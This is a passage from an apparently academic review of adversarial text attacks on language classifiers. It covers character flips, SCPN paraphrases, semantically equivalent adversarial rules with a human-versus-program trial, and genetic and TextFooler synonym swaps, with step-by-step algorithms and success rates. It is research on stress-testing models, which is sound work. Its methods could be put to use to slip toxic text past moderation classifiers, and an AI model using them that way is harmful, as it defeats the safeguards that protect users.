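The rules did better against BERT, and the human variants did better against RoBERTa. Le and colleagues attribute the difference to capital letters. Their version of BERT ignored capitalization, so "democRATs" was the same as "democrats", while RoBERTa treated the two as different. Combining the rules with the human variants gave the best results on both models.

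The human variants had a clearer advantage with readers. Le and colleagues took comments on which both attacks had succeeded and showed people the two altered versions beside the original. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference and 1 means that everyone prefers ANTHRO, crowd workers averaged 0.82 and professional annotators 0.75 when asked which version better preserved the meaning. Crowd workers averaged 0.71 and professionals 0.70 when asked which version a person was more likely to have written. These scores compare the two attacks, so they don't show how many of either attack's texts were valid examples.

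Training on human-written variants helped only partly, much as in the translation study. On toxic comments, it reduced ANTHRO's success rate against BERT from 72% to 41%. When the attack could also use TextBugger's rules, the rate fell only from 82% to 72%.

### Whether readers can repair the text

Ribeiro and colleagues objected that character flips can make a question "nonsensical". Their example changes "What has been the result of this publicity?" to "What haL been the result of this publicity?" A question-answering system then shortened its answer from "increased scrutiny on teacher misconduct" to "teacher misconduct", which is wrong. "Nonsensical" seems too strong, since most readers would see that "haL" should be "has". But few people would type "haL" by accident, so the objection is fair if the aim is to find errors that ordinary users will run into.

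Psychologists have found that people read misspelled text well. Belinkov and Bisk cite research in which jumbled letters slowed reading by only 11%, and other work in which readers often failed to notice swapped letters. In their own, much smaller check, one German speaker correctly translated a single scrambled sentence. HotFlip's topic test also suggests that people can read text well when about one character in 25 is altered.

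A flip that produces another real word is harder to repair, because the reader may not realise anything is wrong. Real words often lie one letter apart, especially short ones. TextBugger turned "garbage" into "garage" and "dumb" into "dub", and an example in *HotFlip* turns "ships" into "hips". HotFlip's vocabulary rule reduces the problem, but only for words in the vocabulary. Gao and colleagues thought such flips would be rare, since there are about 8 billion strings of seven letters and dictionaries often hold no more than 50,000 words, but this calculation treats a misspelling as a random string.

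The number and position of the errors also matter. Attacks target the words that most affect the classifier's output, and in a short review these may be the only words that express an opinion. A reader who can't recover such a word may be unable to tell the correct label. The argument that readers can correct typos is therefore convincing for a few non-word errors in a long text, but not for 30 errors in a 41-word story. Nobody should count an example like that as valid without asking readers.

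### Misspelled text and recent models

Recent language models are much more robust to misspellings, but typos still lower their scores. In *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), single-letter typos in 5% of words reduced the accuracy of GPT-4o mini on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 82.10% to 74.85%. With typos in 75% of words, the model scored 68.78%. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7% to 51.01% at the 5% level. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) likewise found that larger models kept more of their accuracy on heavily altered French text.

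Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, put keyboard typos in 10% of the words in four reasoning tests. GPT-5.4's average accuracy fell from 90.8% to 81.5%. With extended reasoning on, accuracy fell further, from 90.5% to 75.8%. Adding fillers such as "um" had little effect on the open models in the study.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to how these models split text into tokens (words or pieces of words). A typo breaks a familiar token into unusual fragments, and the model gives these too much weight. This is a milder version of the problem that DeepWordBug exploited, since the model still receives some of the word instead of a marker for an unknown word. But on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, most failures involved damaged numbers. A reader can't restore a mistyped number either, so part of that loss may come from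 questions whose original answer could no longer be worked out.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) checked for this problem in *Brittlebench*. A language model reviewed samples of all their altered questions, and three experts labelled samples of those most likely to have lost their meaning. Overall, 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the crucial information. Typos lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on MMLU by about 2%. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) reports an average loss of only 3% for GPT-5.4 on mathematics problems, across 13 kinds of alteration that go well beyond misspelling.

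The losses vary so much partly because the tests use different tasks and amounts of noise. Some tests, such as Belinkov and Bisk's, also apply typos at random or by fixed rules, whereas HotFlip searches for the letter changes that do the most damage to a particular model. The average loss from ordinary typos therefore probably understates the loss a targeted search could cause.

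## Automatic paraphrases and the first trial against people, 2018

A misspelling looks like a mistake even when readers can easily correct it. In 2018, two groups instead tried to fool models with correctly spelled paraphrases, and both used machine translation to produce them. In *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018) trained a network to rewrite a sentence with a chosen grammatical structure. Ribeiro and colleagues used a program to look for small rewordings that change a model's answer, then ran a trial in which people and the program attacked the same inputs and models. The program matched crowd workers at breaking single inputs and did much better than experts at writing general rules, but the second task suited a program.

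### Paraphrases with a chosen structure

Iyyer and colleagues' program, the syntactically controlled paraphrase network (SCPN), takes a sentence and a template for the structure of its paraphrase. Given "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes" and a template that starts with a subordinate clause, it produced "when the time comes, you'll be a great thief".

To learn this, the network needed a huge number of sentence pairs with the same meaning but different structures, and no large public collection of paraphrased sentences existed. Iyyer and colleagues therefore used back-translation, translating a sentence into another language and back, which usually produces a similar meaning in somewhat different wording. They took more than 50 million such pairs from a collection that Wieting and Gimpel describe in *ParaNMT-50M* (2017). The collection started from English sentences that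 already had Czech versions, so a program only had to translate the Czech into English.

Iyyer and colleagues then ran a parser, a program that divides a sentence into nested phrases, on both sentences in each pair. They used the top two levels of each parse as the template. For "She drove home", these levels are a sentence made up of a noun phrase ("She") and a verb phrase ("drove home"). The network could then learn from each pair how to rewrite one sentence in the structure of the other.

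SCPN writes a paraphrase one word at a time. Its internal state at step t is

hₜ = LSTM([wₜ₋₁; aₜ; zₜ]),

where wₜ₋₁ is the previous word, aₜ is a weighted summary of the original sentence, and zₜ is a weighted summary of the target parse. The weights change at each step, so the network can concentrate on the part of the parse that it is currently filling in. An ordinary paraphrasing network lacks zₜ. When Iyyer and colleagues removed it, the network reused the original sentence's template for 38.6% of its paraphrases.

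In early experiments, the network often lost the original sentence's meaning and wrote short, formulaic sentences when it had only a template to follow. Iyyer and colleagues solved this by training another network of the same design to expand the template into a full parse, which SCPN then follows.

Some templates still don't suit some sentences. One turned the burglar sentence into "look at the time the thief comes". Iyyer and colleagues therefore used only the 20 most common templates. They also kept only paraphrases whose word sequences overlapped with the original's by at least 0.5 and whose similarity score, calculated from numerical representations of the two sentences, was at least 0.7.

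### How many sentences the paraphrases broke

Crowd workers rated 100 filtered paraphrases whose structure differed from the original's. They judged 62.3% to be grammatical paraphrases, 19.3% to be ungrammatical paraphrases, and 18.3% not to be paraphrases at all. Ordinary back-translation through Czech did about as well, at 65.0%, 17.3% and 17.7%. Controlling the structure therefore reduced quality only slightly, but nearly two in five of SCPN's outputs were faulty even after filtering.

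For the attack, SCPN paraphrased each sentence with ten randomly chosen templates. A sentence counted as broken if the target model labelled the original correctly but mislabelled at least one paraphrase. Unlike HotFlip, SCPN doesn't use the target model to decide which changes to try, though Iyyer and colleagues suggested adding this in future work.

The targets were two LSTMs. One labelled film reviews from the SST dataset as positive or negative, and the other judged how two short sentences from the SICK dataset were related. Iyyer and colleagues also attacked both with ten back-translations of each sentence. To check the breaks, they asked crowd workers to label random samples of 100 and counted how often the workers' labels matched the originals.

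| Task | Attack | Sentences broken | Breaks whose label workers confirmed | Product of the two | Sentences broken after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | SCPN | 41.8% | 77.1% | 32% | 31.4% |
| Film reviews | Back-translation | 20.2% | 68.1% | 14% | 20.0% |
| Sentence pairs | SCPN | 33.8% | 77.7% | 26% | 19.8% |
| Sentence pairs | Back-translation | 20.4% | 81.0% | 17% | 11.2% |

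SCPN broke more sentences than back-translation on both tasks, and the label check doesn't reverse this. The products only roughly estimate the valid rate, because workers judged individual paraphrases, while a sentence needs only one valid paraphrase out of ten to count as broken.

As with HotFlip's topic test, these labels don't show that the meaning survived. One review called a film "moody, heartbreaking, and filmed in a natural, unforced style". SCPN's version begins "so he's filmed in a natural, unforced style", which drops two adjectives and calls the film "he". A reader can still tell that it is positive, so it would pass the check. Other breaks kept the meaning much better. The classifier also changed its answer when SCPN turned "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure".

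SCPN did far worse on quiz questions, which are full of names and titles. *Trick Me If You Can* (2018) applied it to the shortest sentence from each question and examined 200 of the paraphrases, of which only six kept all the original information. A clue about an elegy by Percy Shelley on the death of John Keats became "name was this elegy on the death of percy shelley", which makes Shelley the dead man instead of Keats. The paper doesn't mention filtering the output as Iyyer and colleagues did, and a filter might have removed some of these failures. Even so, the quality of the paraphrases clearly depends on the kind of text.

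A later test also gives a much lower figure for film reviews. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, ran SCPN and other attacks on BERT and RoBERTa to build a set of reliable test cases. SCPN's success rate was 65.37% before they selected the cases and 6.88% afterwards. They also discarded any paraphrase that didn't fool all of their models, though many of these may have been valid breaks of a single model, so 6.88% is not the rate of valid breaks.

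Iyyer and colleagues also retrained the target models with SCPN's paraphrases added to the training data. The share of broken film reviews fell from 41.8% to 31.4%, and that of broken sentence pairs from 33.8% to 19.8%. Accuracy on ordinary tests hardly changed. Training on back-translations helped with sentence pairs but not with film reviews, probably because back-translations vary too little in structure. Iyyer and colleagues warned that their result shows robustness only to the templates SCPN used, since the same templates produced both the training paraphrases and the attacks.

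### Scoring whether two sentences mean the same

Ribeiro and colleagues were looking for bugs that ordinary users might run into, so they required an attack to keep the meaning of the text. They define a semantically equivalent adversary, or SEA, as a text x′ that means the same as the original x but changes the prediction of the model f:

SEA(x, x′) = 1 if SemEq(x, x′) = 1 and f(x) ≠ f(x′), and 0 otherwise.

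SemEq is 1 if the two texts are equivalent and 0 if they aren't. Checking whether the prediction changed takes one query, but equivalence is much harder to check. In *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models (ACL 2018)*, a reading group's post about the paper, Nie (2019) reports the objection that nobody has a precise and objective definition of meaning. Two sentences can also have the same effect in a particular task without being synonymous.

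Ribeiro and colleagues estimated equivalence with translation models. Their program translates a sentence x into French and Portuguese, then back into English, and combines the two routes to give each possible paraphrase x′ a probability P(x′|x). Because the models have learned what normal English looks like, an unnatural sentence gets a low probability even if its words are close in meaning to the originals.

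The raw probabilities aren't comparable between sentences, because all the paraphrases of one sentence share a total probability of 1. If a sentence has many good paraphrases, each gets only a small share. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate this in their slides with the texts "good movie" and "good":

| Original | Candidate | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| good movie | good movie | 0.35 | 1 |
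| good movie | good film | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| good movie | great movie | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| good | good | 0.70 | 1 |
| good | great | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| good | excellent | 0.05 | 0.07 |

Changing "good" to "great" has a probability of 0.10 in one text and 0.20 in the other, although the change is the same. The score corrects this by dividing by the probability of getting the original sentence back:

S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′|x) / P(x|x)).

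Both changes now score 0.29. The minimum caps the score at 1 if a paraphrase is more probable than the original.

The program treats two texts as equivalent if the score is at least 0.0008. Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowd workers to judge candidate paraphrases, then chose the threshold that best separated equivalent paraphrases from the rest. A paraphrase can pass when it is only 1/1,250 as probable as the original, but the score still favours short edits, because a sentence's probability is the product of its words' probabilities and falls quickly as more words change. If each replacement were a tenth as probable as the original word, three replacements would score 0.001 and pass, while four would score 0.0001 and fail.

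To attack a model, the program generates paraphrases and queries the model with them until the answer changes or the score falls below the threshold. This black-box attack needs only the model's answer, not its confidence. In one example, a system that answers questions about pictures answered "pink" to "What color is the tray?" but "green" when the question used "colour" or began with "Which color". It also answered "green" to the ungrammatical "How color is tray?", which had the lowest score of the successful paraphrases in the example.

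Researchers can now use a language model to judge equivalence. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) asks a model whether two queries entail each other and whether both would have the same correct answer.

### From single breaks to general rules

A developer can't read thousands of SEAs, so Ribeiro and colleagues turned them into search-and-replace rules, which they call semantically equivalent adversarial rules (SEARs). If changing "What color is it?" to "Which color is it?" breaks a model, the program generates the rule "What → Which". It also generates narrower rules that include the next word ("What color → Which color") and more general ones that replace a word with its part of speech ("What NOUN → Which NOUN").

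The program then keeps only the rules that, by its own score, produce an equivalent sentence at least 90% of the time. "What → Which" fails because it produces questions such as "Which is he doing?", but "What NOUN → Which NOUN" passes.

From the remaining rules, the program picks a small set R that breaks as many different inputs as possible:

maximise Σₓ max S(x, r(x)) · SEA(x, r(x)),

where r(x) is the text after rule r has changed it, the sum covers every text in a reference dataset, and the maximum is over the rules in R. Each text counts only once, through the rule that breaks it with the highest score. Suppose that one rule breaks 70 texts, another breaks 60 of the same 70, and a third breaks 20 different ones. If every score is 1, the program should choose the rule that breaks 70 and the rule that breaks 20, because the other rule adds nothing.

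Finding the best set is too slow when there are many rules, so the program repeatedly adds the rule that increases the total most. For this kind of problem, this greedy method always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible total.

These are some of the rules it found. A flip is a correct prediction that becomes wrong after the rule changes the text.

| Task | Rule | Correct predictions flipped |
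|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | ? → ?? | 3% |
| Questions about a picture | What NOUN → Which NOUN | 3.9% |
| Questions about a picture | color → colour | 2.2% |
| Film reviews | movie → film | 2% |
| Film reviews | is → was | 4% |

The training data explains some of these failures. The picture system's training questions began with "What", "Where", "When", "Who", "Why" or "How", but never with "Which". Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that "colour" caused errors because the data came mostly from Americans.

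The flip rate can make a rule look weaker than it is because, as Nie reports from the group's discussion, it doesn't show how many inputs the rule applies to. If only 2.2% of the questions contain the word "color", a 2.2% flip rate means the spelling rule changed the model's answer to every one of them.

### Crowd workers against the program

Ribeiro and colleagues claimed to be the first to evaluate how well people write adversarial text. The 2017 contest had already scored human breakers, but the 2018 trial gave people and the program the same inputs and let both check whether each change altered the model's answer.

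The trial used two tasks. The picture system chose from four possible answers to a question about an image. The sentiment model labelled sentences from film reviews. It was fastText, a simple classifier that used single words and pairs of words, and it had been trained on reviews from a different site. For each task, Ribeiro and colleagues picked 100 random inputs that the model had answered correctly and showed each one to three crowd workers. The workers had ten attempts to change the model's answer without changing the input's meaning, then chose the successful version closest to the original.

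For the program, the researchers took the successful paraphrase with the highest score. In a third condition, workers saw the program's five best paraphrases and chose the closest one. Other crowd workers then rated every submitted text from 1 (unrelated to the original) to 5 (exactly the same meaning), and could see the picture if there was one. At least ten people rated each text, and a text counted as a success if its median rating was 4 or higher.

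With three workers for each of 100 inputs, there were 300 comparisons per task:

| Result | Picture questions | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Only the person succeeded | 47 | 45 |
| Only the program succeeded | 54 | 47 |
| Both succeeded | 54 | 31 |
| Neither succeeded | 145 | 177 |
| Person's success rate | 33.7% | 25.3% |
| Program's success rate | 36% | 26% |
| Success rate of people choosing from the program's top five | 45% | 33% |

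The program and the people performed about equally well. The program led by 2.3 percentage points on picture questions and 0.7 on film reviews. It had only 100 separate results per task, because the researchers compared each of its paraphrases with three workers, so differences this small could easily be luck. The researchers nevertheless claim in the abstract that the method generates good adversaries "for more instances than humans". This is convincing only for the condition in which people chose from the program's suggestions.

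Human selection also inflates the advantage of SEAs over HotFlip. Ribeiro and colleagues compared HotFlip's yield of about 1.6% on film reviews with about 33% for SEAs, but the SEA figure includes people choosing from the program's top five. The program alone reached 26%.

In roughly a third of the comparisons, only the worker or only the automatic method succeeded, so using both broke more inputs than using either alone. At least one of them succeeded in 52% of the comparisons on picture questions and 41% on film reviews. The human rate is an average for individual workers. Pooling the workers' attempts would have given each input three chances to break, but the researchers don't report the pooled rate.

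The results also leave out how often each side fooled the model before the meaning check. A worker who never changed the model's answer and one who changed it by altering the meaning both count as failures, so these figures don't show which problem was more common.

### What each side found

People made much larger changes than the program did. On picture questions, the average edit distance, which counts inserted, deleted and replaced characters, was 18.1 for people and 6.2 for the program. On film reviews, it was 43.3 for people and 9.0 for the program.

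The program found small edits that the workers had missed. It changed "Where are the men?" to "Where are the males?" and "What kind of meat" to "What sort of meat". In a film review, it only had to change "They are" to "They're".

The workers often restructured the sentence. One changed "Where is the blue van?" to "What is the blue van's location?", and another changed "Also great directing and photography" to "Photography and directing were on point". They could also use details from the picture, as when "How many suitcases?" became "How many suitcases are sitting on the shelf?", which fooled the model and passed the meaning check.

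People and the program missed breaks for different reasons. Workers could have written "males" or "They're" but didn't. The program probably couldn't find the restructured sentences, because paraphrases made by translation tend to keep the original structure and the score penalises large changes. SCPN could produce some of these reorderings, but no program could infer from the question alone that the suitcases are on a shelf.

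### Experts writing rules

Ribeiro and colleagues also recruited 26 experts to compete with the program's general rules. These were students, graduates and professors who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning or language processing. Nie objected that the experts should have been linguistics students, since the task requires knowing how to rephrase sentences.

The experts could browse the validation data, edit sentences and see the model's predictions. They could also write search-and-replace rules and immediately see how many mistakes each rule caused and which sentences it changed. Ribeiro and colleagues asked them to cause as many mistakes as possible with rules that kept the sentences' meaning, and to submit their ten best. The researchers suggested spending about 15 minutes on each task.

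Each expert then reviewed 20 of the program's rules for each task and accepted those that kept the meaning. Only the first ten accepted rules counted. The researchers compared these with the rules the same expert had written.

| Measure (average per expert) | Picture questions | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions flipped by the expert's rules | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Correct predictions flipped by the program's accepted rules | 14.2% | 10.9% |
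| Correct predictions flipped by both sets together | 15.7% | 12.5% |
| Time spent writing rules | 16.9 minutes | 12.9 minutes |
| Time spent reviewing the program's rules | 10.1 minutes | 5.4 minutes |
| Program's rules accepted, out of 20 | 8.69 | 17.32 |

The program's rules caused almost five times as many mistakes as the experts' rules on picture questions, and more than three times as many on film reviews. The exact choice of rules can't explain so large a difference. But adding the experts' rules to the program's raised the total by 1.5 or 1.6 percentage points, so about half of the mistakes the experts' rules caused were ones that the program's rules had missed.

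People had to review the program's rules, especially those for picture questions. Its filter was supposed to remove rules that often changed the meaning, but the experts still rejected more than half of those they saw. The rejected rules included one that produced "Where is the water bottles" and another that changed "on" to "in". Ribeiro and colleagues attribute these errors to the translation score, which doesn't penalise changed prepositions enough and favours common words.

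No independent readers checked the rules that counted. The experts judged both their own rules and the program's, and may have been more lenient towards one set. Whether a rule keeps the meaning is also open to interpretation. Changing "is" to "was" in a review alters the tense but not the reviewer's verdict. Another generated rule changes "The movie is terrible" to "It is terrible", which no longer says what is terrible.

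### Training on the rules, and rephrasing since

Ribeiro and colleagues used the rules that at least 20 of the 26 experts had accepted, four for picture questions and 16 for film reviews, to repair the models. They applied these rules to the training data, added the changed examples and retrained both models. The error rate on inputs altered by the same rules fell from 12.6% to 1.4% for picture questions and from 12.6% to 3.4% for film reviews.

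Performance on ordinary inputs stayed about the same. The error rate rose from 44.4% to 45.7% on picture questions and fell from 22.1% to 21.3% on film reviews, differences no larger than retraining with another random seed would cause. But the researchers tested the repair with the same rules they had used in training, so the results don't show whether the models had become robust to other paraphrases. They didn't test the retrained models on the sentences that crowd workers had written.

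Much newer models still lose accuracy on reworded questions. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, tested 23 language models on questions that another language model had rewritten. Replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy on the MMLU exam by an average of 7.72 percentage points, while changing the sentence structure lowered it by only 1.64. GPT-5-mini, for example, scored 80.0% on the original questions and lost 9.3 points when words were replaced with synonyms and 1.8 when the sentence structure changed.

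These losses aren't comparable with SCPN's results, because SCPN had ten attempts to break each sentence and needed only one to succeed. Kostić and colleagues made one rewritten version for each type of change and didn't search for one that would fool a particular model. Some of the synonyms also damaged the questions. In a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the correct answer changed from "Hierarchy of needs", the name of his theory, to "Ladder of necessities". A student who knew the theory might hesitate too, so part of the 7.72-point loss may come from questions whose meaning had changed slightly.

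### What the 2018 design favoured

Ribeiro and colleagues counted only edits that preserved the meaning. This rule did not disadvantage their program, which was built to paraphrase, but it excluded the label-changing edits that made up most of Ohio State's successful pairs in 2017. A worker could also lose credit for a rewrite that kept a review's verdict but added or dropped a detail. People made longer edits, so they had more chances to change a detail in this way.

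The same raters answered the same question about both sides' paraphrases, which makes this check much fairer than the contest's. The program still had some advantage, because Ribeiro and colleagues had set its threshold from crowd workers' judgments of equivalence, while the people in the trial had to guess how strict the raters would be.

The limit of ten attempts applied only to people. The program could query the model with every generated paraphrase above the threshold, and Ribeiro and colleagues don't report how many that was. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) allowed both people and a language model up to ten attempts. Ten attempts also give a person little chance to learn a model's weaknesses, especially when the only feedback is whether the answer changed.

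Some conditions helped the people instead. Unlike the program, they could see the pictures. The researchers also judged the program by a single paraphrase, although its top five often included a good one that it had ranked lower. But the trial used only questions and single sentences, which helped the program because its translation models were inaccurate on long texts.

The rule-writing task favoured the program more clearly. The program built its candidate rules from breaks across an entire dataset and chose the set that broke the most inputs. An expert had about 15 minutes to do the same by reading examples and trying ideas. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that the task was hard for people, but saw this as another reason to use a program. Their conclusion is fair for a developer who wants a list of common bugs, though the result is much weaker evidence that programs are better at finding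 new kinds of failure.

The rule format also excluded much of what people did well. A search-and-replace rule can change "What color" to "Which color" throughout a dataset, but it can't easily turn "Where is the blue van?" into "What is the blue van's location?", because the phrase it would have to move could be any length. It also can't add a detail from a picture. The word-swap rule in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* later restricted people further.

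## Synonym swaps found by search, 2018–2019

The paraphrasing attacks of 2018 relied on translation models, which often lost part of a sentence's meaning. Other researchers tried a simpler edit, swapping some of a sentence's words for synonyms and keeping the rest. Two well-known examples are the genetic attack of Alzantot and Sharma and TextFooler, from *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019). Both fooled classifiers on most of the texts they attacked, and human raters usually still gave the altered texts their original labels. But some of the replacement words weren't synonyms, and the raters never had to say directly whether the meaning had survived.

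### Where the substitutes come from

Both attacks find substitutes by comparing word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. A program learns the vectors from large amounts of text and gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. This puts both "costly" and "inexpensive" near "expensive", since people use all three words when they talk about prices. An attack that treated all nearby words as synonyms would often reverse the meaning of a sentence.

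Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, reduced this problem by adjusting existing vectors to fit 31,828 pairs of known synonyms and 12,802 pairs of antonyms. Their method minimises the sum of three costs:

- d′ for each pair of synonyms
- max(0, 1 − d′) for each pair of antonyms
- max(0, d′ − d) for each pair of words that started close together

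Here d is the distance between two words before the adjustment and d′ is the distance after it. Distance is 1 minus cosine similarity, so it is 0 if two vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. The method pulls synonyms together and pushes antonyms apart until they are at right angles. The last term keeps other words near their old neighbours. Before the adjustment, the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" included "cheaper" and "inexpensive". Afterwards they were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford".

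### The genetic attack

The genetic attack is a black-box attack that uses the target model's confidence scores. It keeps a population of 60 altered versions of a text and combines the most promising ones over up to 20 generations.

Every change comes from the same short procedure:

1. Pick a word at random, favouring words with many near neighbours and skipping common articles and prepositions.
2. Find its eight nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted vectors, and drop any that are further away than 0.5.
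3. Use a language model, which estimates how likely a word is in its context, to keep the four that fit the surrounding words best.
4. Query the target model with each remaining word in place, and keep the one that most raises its confidence in the wrong label.

The attack runs this procedure 60 times on the original text to create the first generation. It then scores each version's fitness, the target model's confidence in the wrong label. If the fittest version gets that label, the attack stops. Otherwise, it copies that version unchanged into the next generation and creates the other 59 by crossover and mutation.

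For crossover, the attack picks two parents with probabilities proportional to their fitness, so a version that scores 0.40 is twice as likely to become a parent as one that scores 0.20. The child takes the word at each position from either parent with equal chance. If one parent has changed "terrible acting" to "horrific acting" and the other has changed "kids" to "youngsters", the child has a one in four chance of inheriting both changes. The attack then mutates the child by running the four-step procedure on it, which usually changes one more word.

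One of Alzantot and Sharma's examples is a review that complained of a film's "terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors". The attack replaced the three uses of "terrible" with "horrific", "horrific" and "horrifying", and changed "kids" to "youngsters" and "considered" to "regarded". The classifier labelled the original negative with 78.0% confidence and the new version positive with 59.8% confidence. A reader would still call the review negative, although "the one part I regarded slightly funny" is no longer good English.

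Alzantot and Sharma attacked an LSTM on 1,000 film reviews that it had labelled correctly, changing at most 20% of the words in each. The attack succeeded on 97% of the reviews and changed 14.7% of the words on average. When they applied the four-step procedure greedily, without a population, the attack succeeded on only 52%.

They also attacked a model that judges whether a second sentence follows from the first or contradicts it. The attack could change only the second sentence, and at most 25% of its words, when the average length was nine words. It succeeded on 70% of the pairs, while the greedy version never succeeded. In one case, replacing "runner" with "racer" changed the model's answer from "follows" to "contradicts".

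### TextFooler

TextFooler also uses the model's confidence scores, but it ranks words instead of choosing them at random. It deletes each word in turn and scores it by how much the model's confidence in the correct label falls. If the deletion changes the label, TextFooler adds the rise in confidence in the new label to the word's score. It then removes stop words, such as "the" and "when", from the ranking.

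Starting with the most important word, TextFooler looks up to 50 near neighbours in the counter-fitted vectors and keeps those with the same part of speech. It then tries each one in the text, converts the whole sentence to a vector before and after the swap, and discards candidates that change the vector too much.

If any remaining candidate changes the label, TextFooler picks the one with the highest sentence similarity and stops. If none does, it keeps the candidate that most lowers the confidence in the correct label and moves on to the next word.

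Here is a short run with invented numbers. A classifier labels "A charming film with a clever script" positive with 96% confidence. TextFooler first ranks the words:

| Deleted word | Confidence in "positive" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| charming | 44% | 0.52 + 0.52 = 1.04 |
| clever | 81% | 0.15 |
| script | 94% | 0.02 |
| film | 95% | 0.01 |

Deleting "charming" changes the label, so its score includes both the fall for "positive" (from 96% to 44%) and the rise for "negative" (from 4% to 56%). TextFooler therefore starts with that word. Suppose three candidates for each word pass the checks:

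| Swap | Resulting text | Confidence in "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| charming → lovely | A lovely film with a clever script | 94% |
| charming → cute | A cute film with a clever script | 71% |
| charming → quaint | A quaint film with a clever script | 63% |
| clever → smart | A quaint film with a smart script | 58% |
| clever → crafty | A quaint film with a crafty script | 43% |
| clever → cunning | A quaint film with a cunning script | 39% |

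None of the first three swaps changes the label, so TextFooler keeps "quaint" and moves on to "clever". Both "crafty" and "cunning" change the label to "negative". If the sentence with "crafty" is more similar to the original, TextFooler returns "A quaint film with a crafty script", even though "cunning" moved the classifier's output further toward "negative".

The run takes 14 queries: one for the original, seven for the deletions and six for the swaps. It is quick because TextFooler never undoes a swap. TextFooler had already replaced "charming", so it never tested "A charming film with a cunning script", which might also have fooled the classifier with only one change.

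A word can matter a great deal to the classifier and still have no harmful synonym. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, changed the ranking to allow for this. A word's saliency is the fall in confidence when a marker for an unknown word replaces it. Their attack converts the saliencies into positive weights that add up to 1, then multiplies each weight by the fall in confidence that the word's best synonym causes:

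score = weight from saliency × fall from the best synonym.

The weights vary only moderately. A word with a saliency of 0.5 gets about 1.5 times the weight of a word with a saliency of 0.1, so the damage from the synonym often determines the order of the swaps. The disadvantage is that the attack has to test every synonym of every word before it makes its first swap.

With the same synonyms, ranking by saliency alone lowered a CNN's accuracy on film reviews from 86.55% to 9.64% and changed 14.38% of the words. The new ranking lowered it to 5.50% and changed only 3.81%. People limited to swapping words also tend to replace high-saliency words, according to *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (2022).

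### The size of the search

If ten words in a text can each be replaced with any of eight substitutes, there are 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible texts, including the original. They all have the same length and word order, so the search space excludes the restructured sentences that crowd workers wrote in the 2018 trial.

The genetic attack can change at most 20% of a text's words, a limit TextFooler does not have. In a ten-word text, this allows only two changed words and reduces the number of possible altered texts from 3.5 billion to 2,960 (80 with one word changed and 2,880 with two). Having so few options helps explain why the genetic attack had more trouble with short sentences than with long reviews.

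TextFooler also has looser similarity rules than the genetic attack. Jin and colleagues report that a substitute needs a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original word, but TextFooler's released code used 0.5, according to a code comment in TextAttack, a software library that reimplements published attacks. Morris and colleagues put the genetic attack's threshold at 0.75.

Jin and colleagues reported that TextFooler succeeded 99.7% of the time against LSTMs on long film reviews and changed 5.1% of the words, compared with 97.0% and 14.7% for the genetic attack. Morris and colleagues later ran both search methods under TextFooler's rules, against BERT on short film reviews. The genetic search succeeded 95.0% of the time and TextFooler's greedy search 91.1%, so TextFooler's higher success rate in the original comparison came from its looser rules. The greedy search was faster, averaging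 77 queries per review compared with about 3,226 for the genetic search.

### How far accuracy fell

Jin and colleagues attacked BERT and several older networks on 1,000 texts per task. The success rates below, calculated from their reported accuracies, are the share of correct predictions that TextFooler turned into errors. The older network shown is an LSTM for the first five tasks and InferSent, a 2017 sentence model, for the sentence-pair tasks.

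| Task | BERT's accuracy before and after | Words changed (BERT) | Success against BERT | Success against the older network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 86.0% → 11.5% | 16.7% | 86.6% | 96.2% |
| Long film reviews | 90.9% → 13.6% | 6.1% | 85.0% | 99.7% |
| Yelp reviews | 97.0% → 6.6% | 13.9% | 93.2% | 97.8% |
| News topics | 94.2% → 12.5% | 22.0% | 86.7% | 95.8% |
| Fake news | 97.8% → 19.3% | 11.7% | 80.3% | 82.6% |
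| Sentence pairs | 89.4% → 4.0% | 18.5% | 95.5% | 95.8% |

BERT resisted TextFooler slightly better than the older networks on every task, but its accuracy still fell below 20% on all of them. On short film reviews averaging 20 words, the attack needed to change only about three.

### What the raters were asked

All three studies checked their altered texts with human raters. Alzantot and Sharma used 20 volunteers, Ren and colleagues used six crowd workers, and Jin and colleagues had two native English speakers complete each task. These were the raters' tasks:

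| Attack | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack | Label the altered review positive or negative | 92.3% of answers matched the original label |
| Genetic attack | Judge the similarity of the two texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different) | Average of 2.23 |
| TextFooler | Label the original and altered texts | Labels agreed for 92% of film reviews and 85% of sentence pairs |
| TextFooler | Judge whether the altered sentence is similar, ambiguous or dissimilar to the original (scored 1, 0.5 and 0) | Average of 0.91 for film reviews and 0.86 for sentence pairs |
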